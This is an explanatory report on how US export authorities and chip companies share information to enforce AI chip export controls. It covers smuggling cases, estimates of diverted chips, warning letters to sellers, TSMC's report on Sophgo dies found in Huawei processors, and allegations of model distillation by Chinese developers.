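# How governments and AI companies share intelligence and chip data to enforce the rules

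## What companies know about AI chips and what regulators can demand

Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful AI chips, the processors that train and run systems such as chatbots. According to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, the government requires a licence to export the highest-performance chips and refuses it by default for exports to China, barring an approved exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

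To enforce the rules, BIS needs to know where the chips are and who uses them. It depends largely on the companies that make, ship or rent out chips for this information. There are many such companies, in several countries, and each sees only a small part of a chip's journey. Smugglers exploit the gaps in what companies can see to carry out diversion, which means moving a lawfully sold item to a country, user or use that the law or the licence does not allow.

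### The records behind one chip

Nvidia, a Californian company with an estimated 80 to 95% of the market, designs most AI chips. It knows how many chips it has ordered and which partner companies will receive them. For big orders, it often also knows who the final customer is supposed to be, because the buyer, the partner and Nvidia tend to negotiate these sales together, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

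A foundry manufactures chips by printing other firms' designs onto silicon wafers. Nvidia mainly uses TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry holds the design data, the name of the firm that placed the order and a count of wafers. A regulator could use these records to learn who is having advanced processors made and roughly how many, but not where they will end up. A packager then mounts the silicon together with stacks of memory, and its production log gives the number of finished, working chips. US rules already require both foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the controls unless its designer is approved or authorised, or unless they can rebut the presumption by other permitted means. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrowed those means, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

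Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo build the chips into machines, typically eight at a time. Their files can tie a chip's serial number to a server, the server to an invoice, and the invoice to a delivery address and a declared end user, meaning the party that will finally use the chips, who may not be the buyer named on the invoice. No other single company's records give an investigator so much at once. But even complete records can be wrong, because they rely on what the customer declares. The Wire China reconstructed from court papers how a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, used a shell company called Hao Global to order more than 7,000 Nvidia chips from Lenovo for about $160 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the first batch was for an American end user, when the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. For the next order he named an AI company in Thailand. Hsu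 has pleaded guilty, and nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo took part.

Chips become harder to trace after they leave the server maker. Servers may pass through several distributors and resellers, each with its own invoices and know-your-customer checks (which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product). None of these companies has records of the whole chain. In an interview on smuggling in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the researcher Jacob Feldgoise says that each of these transactions creates an opportunity for diversion.

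The data centre's operator could report directly where the chips are. It has an inventory of its racks, and the machines can send telemetry, which is automatic data about their identity, state and use. But the operator may be the smuggler's accomplice, or may house the chips only for a while. Grunewald and Fist describe a case, first reported by The Information, in which a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips through a Malaysian shell company. A broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that any visiting Nvidia inspectors would find the chips there. Some weeks later the chips went to China, so an inspection report that was accurate in the first month would have been useless by the third.

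A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them without moving any hardware, and only the cloud provider's account details, payment records and usage logs would show it. For years US rules generally allowed this. Morrison Foerster reports that since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Whether an exporter needs a licence can therefore depend on who the renter is and who its parent company is.

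### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Nvidia's filings show that sales figures, which outsiders often start with when tracing chips, can mislead. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, a commentary in Fortune, gives the figures for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. Customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, of Nvidia's revenue, while goods shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. At least $21 billion of products were therefore billed to Singapore but shipped elsewhere.

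Nvidia says customers centralise their invoicing in Singapore, which is a common practice, and the two percentages don't show that the goods went to China. But careful readers have misread the figures. Grunewald and Fist treat the 18% as exports to Singapore and argue that a region with so few AI companies could hardly need that many chips. The shipping figure greatly weakens that argument, though their other evidence does not depend on it. Nvidia has since changed its method and counts revenue by where the customer has its headquarters. This is no better a guide to where the chips go, and according to Caro, Nvidia acknowledges in its latest annual report that the end customer and the shipping location may differ.

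### What BIS can ask for

The controls depend first on a chip's performance. The October 2023 version set the main threshold by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A chip is controlled if it scores 4,800 or more, and denser chips are controlled at lower scores. Nvidia's H100 scores nearly 16,000. Because nearly all such chips use American technology, the rules cover a chip made in Taiwan and sold from Malaysia to China even if it never enters the United States.

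Other rules depend on who the customer is. The Entity List names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually refuses to grant it. A September 2025 rule would extend that treatment to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027.

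Licence applications are the most orderly source of information the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has. The exporter must name the parties, the goods, the quantity and the intended use before anything ships. BIS processed about 30,500 applications for goods of all kinds in calendar 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. But BIS receives no application for a sale that needs no licence, and until November 2026 most sales of AI chips to Malaysian or Singaporean companies needed none. The new rule extends the licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts certain American-owned buyers there if the exporter reports the transaction. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

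BIS has to seek out any other information itself. The export regulations require the parties to a covered transaction to keep their records for five years. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the agency's main legal basis, lets it inspect those records and compel documents or testimony by subpoena. These powers are effective against a company with an office or assets in the United States. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur with neither can ignore a demand, though it risks losing access to American goods.

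Officials also make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are in the place and with the user named in the paperwork. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, covering all kinds of goods. Only 54 took place before shipment, compared with 30,500 licence applications. Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese law and a bilateral agreement reportedly restrict what BIS can investigate inside China. A check may therefore show that a server is missing from Malaysia, but it will seldom locate that server if it has been moved to China.

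The remaining sources depend on people volunteering information. In a voluntary self-disclosure, a company reports its own possible violation in the hope of a lighter penalty. Tips come from competitors, employees and bystanders. The Hao Global case shows how valuable they can be. The first shipment reached Hong Kong in late 2024 with little difficulty. BIS agents detained part of the second in Atlanta in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the ring then moved its goods through warehouses near New York and covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In May, agents "received information" about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and sent an undercover officer. Two further defendants had pleaded not guilty when The Wire China described the case in early 2026. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that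 American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments they thought at high risk of diversion.

Companies' goodwill matters for getting this kind of information, and it may be declining. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. BIS's annual report says the bureau answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before, but answering companies' questions is not quite the same as consulting them.

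### Who else may see company data

The 2018 Act requires BIS to keep licence applications, its decisions on them and evidence from investigations confidential, even if someone files a freedom-of-information request, unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that release serves the national interest. Congressional committees with jurisdiction can obtain the material on request, but they may not publish what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee finds that withholding it would harm the national interest. The Trade Secrets Act separately makes it a crime for officials to leak business secrets.

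There are good reasons to keep licence applications confidential. They can reveal prices, customers and product plans, and firms would write more guarded ones if rivals could read them. But confidentiality also means that almost nobody outside government can test what BIS knows or how well it uses that knowledge. A server maker with doubts about a buyer cannot look up whether a competitor was refused a licence for the same buyer last year. Independent investigators have to work from other material. *Covert Compute*, a C4ADS study (Kondi, 2026), used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate registries to trace likely routes into China.

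### Staff and money

*BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The enforcement unit received $122 million of that. It had 299 positions, and 25 of its officials were stationed abroad, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, the testimony of the agency's head (Kessler, 2026). The unit polices chips along with everything from firearms to aircraft parts.

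For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $450 million, including $301 million for enforcement, which would pay for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill provides $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Kessler, who was asking for the money, told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin", and outside analysts agree. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar (2026) describes an agency with a small budget and outdated technology, and doubts that even $450 million would fully close the gap.

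The agency grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. Its duties grew faster, especially from 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and the first chip controls began. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, where much of the suspected smuggling passes through. They put the 2024 enforcement budget at $55 million and estimated that smugglers' profits from just three reported cases exceeded it.

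### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a count of the advanced AI chips smuggled into China. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. The closest match is a median estimate of 466,000 in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The paper compares its results with two earlier estimates, one from the CNAS paper and one published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025.

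| Estimate (chips) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The figures are medians, so they do not add up exactly across years. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, according to the model that produced it. Grunewald and Fist, who round their figure to 140,000, used press investigations to set plausible ranges for quantities such as the number of Chinese vendors and the chips each sells in a year, then combined them. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers, some probably fake.

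Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first used the CNAS method for resales, which multiplies the number of vendors by sales per vendor. The second added up the diverted chips in public allegations, then adjusted the total for false claims and undetected smuggling. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI expressed the results in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. Its combined median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total computing power for AI, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

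Most of the uncertainty comes from one guess, the share of diversion that ever becomes known. Epoch AI puts it between 10 and 80%, with a median of 25%, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same set of known cases, the low end implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end. The known cases are uncertain too, because those of Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list, and neither had been proved in court when Epoch AI published in April 2026. The three estimates are also not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model.

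Trade records are more important evidence of chip smuggling than the sums involved suggest. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but more ordinary causes could explain part of it, such as Malaysian-made servers that reach China through a third country. It seems safe to conclude that at least tens of thousands of chips are smuggled each year. The total could be in the hundreds of thousands, depending on what share of smuggling is assumed to be detected.

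### The seller's conflict of interest

The company that knows the most about a chip earns money from selling it and may be punished for what it reveals. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proof that the company knew of the violation, but Grunewald and Fist report that it is reluctant to. A seller who investigates a doubtful customer therefore risks losing the order or, if the goods have already shipped, learning something that would make its next sale a crime. Grunewald and Fist conclude that existing rules reward companies for knowing as little as possible about who ends up with their chips, as long as they do the minimum checks.

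Nvidia's public statements closely follow that legal line. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told senators that he did believe computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his prepared testimony, he said that, to the best of his belief, Nvidia had not sold controlled chips to buyers it thought were sending them on to China or were going to (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). That may well be true, but a company could truthfully say the same without ever having checked where its chips went.

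Huang defends Nvidia by saying that no company can stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia wants to share information with the government. The first claim has some merit, since a chip designer cannot see what is in a reseller's warehouse. Grunewald and Fist answer that Nvidia could refuse to supply partners who do not check their own customers, and that this would cover most cases. Sellers also have a selfish reason to prevent smuggling, because it can lead to wider controls. In November 2026, BIS cited diversion risks when it extended licence requirements to five more countries. But wider controls affect every seller, however careful, while the firm that fills a doubtful order keeps the profit.

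Some proposals would involve people whose income does not depend on selling the chips. Avellar suggests that BIS accredit independent auditors to inspect chips and customers, though no such system exists yet. Grunewald and Fist want rewards for whistleblowers, which a bipartisan Senate bill proposed in April 2025. Their model is the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme, which they say has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011.

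## Government warnings to companies about suspect buyers

BIS can also pass information to the companies that sell chips. A seller sees little beyond its own customer's orders, while BIS can compare them with other firms' reports, trade data and government files, so it may suspect a buyer long before the seller does. BIS (2024) explained in guidance the different warnings it gives and what a company should do about each. Speaking about that guidance, Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, called partnership with industry and universities "a cornerstone" of his strategy (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks*, 2024).

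### Public lists and private letters

The Entity List is public and applies to anyone who deals in goods covered by US export rules. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to add. The committee can add a party on much less than proof. According to a BIS (2025) notice of additions to the list, it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. When BIS listed the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed in November 2026, months after allegations against it had become public, it cited a risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

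Once a company is on the list, a seller must get a licence before supplying it. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes how Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-making equipment, kept supplying a Chinese customer in 2021 and 2022 although BIS had listed that customer in 2020. Applied Materials sent the machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to China, without applying for a licence. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows.

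The list covers only the parties named on it, so a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not named. The suspended rule on companies at least half owned by listed parties would cover many such subsidiaries. It would also make a significant minority stake held by a listed party a red flag, a sign of possible diversion that a seller must look into before shipping.

BIS can act faster, and privately, by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence before sending particular items to particular parties or destinations. The letter also sets out how BIS will judge applications. A company that ships without the licence faces the same civil and criminal penalties as for any other breach of export rules. The Star's *US companies to halt AI chip shipments to China* (2026) explains that these letters let the Commerce Department avoid the long process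 of writing a rule. The department used them in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's and AMD's sales of top AI chips to China, and again in April 2026 over Hua Hong, a Chinese chipmaker whose Huali unit was developing more advanced production. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor without one can keep selling unless another rule stops it.

BIS sends a red-flag letter to warn a company that one of its customers may have illegally passed on items of the same type that the company previously sold it. The letter does not impose a licence requirement, but under BIS's 2024 guidance the company should look for positive evidence that the customer has stopped. It should record what it learned, how it verified this and why it decided to go ahead. If it cannot resolve the doubt, it should refuse the order or apply for a licence.

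Under Project Guardian, BIS also asks companies to watch for a named buyer or for inquiries about a certain product. If the buyer turns up, the company should refuse or at least suspend the order and call the nearest BIS enforcement office. These requests therefore also make companies a source of information for investigators.

The mildest warning is a supplier-list letter, which names foreign companies that BIS thinks have supplied or helped destinations of concern. BIS may send it to firms that have never dealt with any of them. Recipients should check any business with the named companies for red flags, but being on the list is not by itself a red flag. The guidance gives only one example, a series of letters that began in March 2024 and concerned goods diverted to Russia. The goods fell under 50 customs categories of products that Russia wants for its weapons programmes, and the names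 came from commercial trade data.

These warnings change a company's legal position as well as what it knows. Under US export rules, awareness of a "high probability" counts as knowledge, and officials can infer it if a seller wilfully avoids the facts. After a red-flag letter, a seller can hardly claim that it had no reason to suspect the customer. BIS treats an unlicensed sale made despite an unresolved warning as grounds for a heavier penalty. It also gives companies credit for helping with a Project Guardian request, even in a later, unrelated case. These policies partly offset sellers' incentive to know as little as possible about their customers, but only at companies that BIS has written to. If one server maker refuses a buyer, the buyer can try another that has received no letter.

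### Red flags for AI chips

In May 2025 BIS published guidance on how smugglers divert AI chips and what sellers should look out for. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that the guidance included warning signs specific to data centres and cloud companies, such as a data centre without enough power, cooling or floor space for the chips it was supposed to receive. At the same time, BIS announced that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, and warned that dealing in certain Chinese-linked AI chips would be presumed to break US rules.

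General guidance like this reaches every seller at once and reveals nothing about investigations, but it doesn't name suspect buyers. Two criminal cases described by Morrison Foerster suggest what warning signs a seller could spot without names. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a Californian company founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips at issue. They allegedly sold to companies with no apparent history of using such hardware, named freight forwarders as the final recipients and took payment from firms that were not receiving the goods. The company had also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people over chips allegedly bought through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry.

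A supplier didn't need secret intelligence to question why a company with an estate agent's name was buying AI chips. The ALX case is less clear-cut. ALX's supplier could have found out how new the company was, but may never have seen its payments from abroad or its shipping papers, and BIS knew the result of the Singapore check. Smugglers can also read the guidance, and the broker who rented space in a Malaysian data centre for 2,400 Nvidia chips had already worked out what an inspector would want to see.

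### Did the rules cover Chinese subsidiaries abroad?

On 31 May 2026, BIS published guidance saying that companies needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Critics replied that for the past year, at least some sellers had not needed one.

The confusion arose from where the requirement sat in the regulations. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives the history. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company, wherever it was located, if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of the regulations, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later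 BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, but it left the rule in the regulations.

BIS argues that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies predated the Diffusion Rule and so was not one of the "new" requirements it had stopped enforcing. On this reading, anyone who sold to such a company without a licence broke the law, even before the guidance appeared. The opposing argument is that the old requirement now existed only inside the rule that BIS had set aside. BIS had not said which parts of that rule would still apply to buyers outside the 45 or so countries already under chip controls. *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Hawkins, Bloomberg) reports that some Trump officials and export control practitioners privately held that no licence was legally required until BIS issued the guidance.

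An anonymous memo dated 29 May, titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", had made the matter urgent. It came from people outside the administration and circulated quickly through the government. It claimed, without giving evidence, that BIS had confirmed the gap to a company in a written advisory opinion that spring. A BIS official told Hawkins that this was false. When asked whether the agency had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official said BIS was reviewing its records.

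It is also unclear how many chips were sold this way, if any. An unnamed industry source quoted by Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said Chinese companies had very likely been buying "at scale". Nvidia said its partners had always behaved as though no gap existed, and some firms did keep applying for licences, for example to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. A single anonymous estimate is weak support for such a large figure, and Nvidia's assurance is not strong evidence either, because Nvidia was describing other companies' conduct and had an interest in the answer.

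An Nvidia official told Reuters that a private Commerce Department letter already required the company to get a licence for such sales, and AMD was under a similar restriction. The disputed gap therefore mattered mainly to the companies that build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers, which is how most of the hardware is sold. Those companies had to interpret a public rule that officials disagreed about.

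BIS's reading seems historically reasonable, because the requirement did predate the Diffusion Rule, but the guidance was a poor warning to sellers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote of "industry-wide confusion" that could have led companies to break the rules inadvertently. The guidance also let operators of existing data centres keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice" if they were acting in good faith. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, when it issued the new licence requirements for data centres and for five more countries. Morrison Foerster notes that even the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centre arrangements with Chinese customers were legal.

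### Why officials hold back

Officials sometimes withhold a suspect's name from sellers, partly to protect their sources. If only four people knew about an order, smugglers could infer from a warning that one of the four was talking or that someone was reading their messages. BIS avoided this problem in its Russia letters by using commercial data, which exposed no secret source. It also recommended a website run by the Trade Integrity Project, a British initiative that publishes the names of companies recorded as shipping sensitive goods to Russia. But trade data can be unreliable for finding smuggled AI chips, because smugglers lie about what they are shipping. In the case involving Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu, the ring allegedly declared its chips as "adapters" and "contactor controllers".

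A warning can also spoil an investigation. A buyer whose order is refused may guess why and move its stock or change its company's name. In the Hsu case, agents sent an undercover officer to a New Jersey warehouse, which would have been pointless if the people there had known BIS was watching. The location trackers that American authorities have reportedly hidden in some shipments work only if those shipments go ahead. Investigators have to weigh the chips they could stop today against the network they might uncover by waiting. While they wait, a seller that hasn't been warned may fill another order.

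Officials must also consider that the buyer may be innocent. Company names are easily confused, and a firm may have resold goods without knowing where they would end up. A seller who gets a red-flag letter has little reason to risk selling to the customer. The customer may then lose its supply without learning why, and BIS's 2024 guidance includes no way for it to contest the letter. An Entity List decision, by contrast, requires specific facts and the agreement of several departments, and the company can see that it has been listed. These safeguards take time, however, and the delay also helps guilty companies.

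Diplomacy can delay a warning even when the facts are not in dispute. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the suspension of the ownership rule to the trade truce between Washington and Beijing. The suspension leaves sellers to judge for themselves whether a subsidiary of a listed company is a safe customer. Officials also have diplomatic reasons to hesitate before listing a company in Singapore or Malaysia, because they need those governments' help with inspections and prosecutions.

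BIS may sometimes fail to warn a company because the agency is overstretched. For each warning, someone has to check the buyer's name, clear it with other departments and write to the company. In July 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to BIS about its staffing, its enforcement and a slowdown in its rule-making. The letter cites press reports of dysfunction, low productivity and low morale at BIS.

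Sellers complain that they cannot act on information they haven't been given. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued similarly when he told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. The complaint is fair when the buyer has lied convincingly, as Hsu did to Lenovo's compliance staff, but much weaker when the seller's own files contain warning signs.

Companies must examine red flags whether or not BIS has sent them a letter. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to a $36 million penalty for shipping about $72 million of sensors and car software to Huawei and its affiliates, which were on the Entity List. Bosch had reported the violations itself. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, said the company had "several opportunities to avoid these violations" if it had been more vigilant, according to BIS.

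BIS could address part of the complaint without revealing more about its sources. Only a few large companies make most AI servers, and BIS could send the same red-flag letter to all of them instead of only to the buyer's previous supplier. This would make it harder for a suspect buyer to move from one seller to the next. It would also increase the risk of leaks, and a mistaken warning would do the customer far more damage.

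### What the intelligence agencies were asked to do

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department lead a new effort with intelligence officials to enforce chip controls worldwide. They would monitor developments in AI computing to identify countries through which chips might be diverted. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security could then carry out more end-use checks in the riskiest countries, especially those where it had no officer.

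This would give BIS better information, but that part of the plan did not propose passing suspects' names on to sellers. In a separate proposal on sharing between government and companies, the plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to circulate warnings about AI-related security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Those warnings would address a different problem from chip smuggling and go to different companies from the ones that sell chips.

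The administration has since taken several steps that fit the plan's aims. It has asked Congress for money to station more BIS officials abroad. In November 2026 it widened the licence requirements in Southeast Asia, and a few days later it listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. These steps don't show how much the intelligence agencies contributed, because BIS could have reached the same decisions from press reports and trade statistics, which had pointed to Southeast Asia for years.

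### Warnings about attempts to copy AI models

The government has made AI developers a more direct promise about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also do it by sending a company's model huge numbers of questions through ordinary customer accounts, and may gain some of that model's abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop.

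In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models in this way on an industrial scale. In a memorandum to government departments, he promised that the administration would share information with US AI companies about these campaigns, including who was behind them and their tactics. It would also help the companies coordinate their defences, work with them to develop good practice, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

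Much of the public evidence had come from the companies. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' China committee that people linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had linked the campaigns to the developers through IP addresses, account details and information from industry partners, and that it was sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

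A developer can see the accounts and the questions sent from them but may not know who is paying for them, while an intelligence agency may know who is responsible but be unable to see the traffic. Developers also have a better reason to speak up than chip sellers do, because a copied model creates a competitor, whereas a chip seller still earns revenue from a diverted chip.

American developers' accusations against Chinese rivals warrant caution, because the developers benefit if Washington restricts those rivals and the account logs behind the accusations are private. A large number of exchanges shows heavy use, but not how much the exchanges improved a rival's model. To establish that, an investigator would need evidence from the rival's training runs, which neither the American companies nor their customers can normally see.

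## How TSMC reported a customer whose chips were found in Huawei processors

In October 2024, TSMC told the US Commerce Department that Huawei had obtained chips it had made, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. TSMC had learned this from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart and sells its findings. TechInsights had taken apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, then regarded as the most advanced AI chip available from a Chinese company.

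The 910B is a package of several dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), and TechInsights found that TSMC had made one of them. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the Commerce Department a couple of weeks before the news broke, according to The Japan Times (2024). Taipei Times (2024) reported that on 23 October TSMC confirmed it had notified the department. DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* gives a slightly different account, in which TSMC contacted the US after receiving a suspicious order for something that resembled the Huawei processor. Both accounts may be true, but the second gives TSMC's staff more of the credit.

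A teardown can identify a die's manufacturer but not the customer who ordered it. TSMC could identify the customer from its own order records, and the die matched one it was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, Sophgo said it obeyed the law and had no direct business with Huawei, and it sent TSMC a report of an internal investigation to support this. There are allegations about how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei, but they have not been proven.

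In November 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had sent TSMC an "is informed" letter barring it from supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used for AI. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. In April 2025 Reuters reported that a US investigation of TSMC could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more. That penalty was still a possibility in the summer of 2026.

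### How many dies TSMC made

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told the centre of more than 2 million dies. A month later, Lennart Heim of RAND told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design, and that they had probably gone to Huawei. The first figure comes from unnamed officials and the second from an outsider's analysis. TSMC's production records contain the exact number, but neither TSMC nor BIS has published it.

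The wafers were worth an estimated $500 million, or roughly $170 to $250 per die. That price is plausible for a large die, so the estimates of value and quantity are compatible. A 910B has about a third of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. Even 2 million 910Bs, ignoring packaging losses, would have about as much computing capacity as all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. If these figures are roughly right, one foundry customer undermined the controls as much as the entire trade in smuggled Nvidia chips.

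### What TSMC could have known

TSMC had the layout of Sophgo's die and could have compared it with an earlier Ascend processor that it manufactured for Huawei before the sanctions. But a redesigned successor might not match closely, and foundries don't normally search one client's confidential designs for traces of another's. BIS acknowledges in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a design file, and that it can be hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway.

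The official warning sign was also too narrow. Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat a product as suspect if it combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to package it into a more powerful product.

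Checking Sophgo's ownership would probably not have helped much. It would have shown that Sophgo was a Chinese company connected to Bitmain, and TSMC could lawfully supply such a company with chips below the performance limit. Sophgo wasn't on the Entity List at the time, and no public record tied it to Huawei.

The size of the order was a better clue. TSMC could have asked Sophgo who was buying millions of large dies, and looked for the products on the market. Sophgo's link to Bitmain may have made the volume seem less strange, since mining companies buy chips in enormous numbers. Still, TSMC had good reason to ask, because it was selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of silicon to a little-known designer. It's hard to see what convincing answer Sophgo could have given if the dies were going to Huawei.

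A laboratory made the discovery because the decisive evidence was inside a finished Huawei product, which neither TSMC nor BIS could easily examine. TechInsights only had to obtain a processor. It also had subscribers who paid for its results, and it risked no sales by publishing them. TechInsights (2025) has since analysed the 910B's successor, the 910C, in the same way. But a laboratory can't start until the product exists, and by then the foundry may have delivered most of the order.

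### The foundry due-diligence rule

BIS published a new rule on 16 January 2025 for foundries and packagers, which had to comply from 31 January. The rule mostly replaces judgements about a chip's performance with properties a manufacturer can measure.

The rule covers logic chips made on a "16/14-nanometre" or finer process, and any with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processors. A foundry or packager must presume that such a chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The customer's word is not enough to rebut this presumption. Unless someone rebuts it in a permitted way, the foundry must follow all the licence requirements for restricted chips. The table shows the rule as BIS issued it in January 2025.

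| Route | Who vouches for the chip | What they must state | Quarterly report to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | One of 33 listed firms, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm | Performance is below the restricted level | No |
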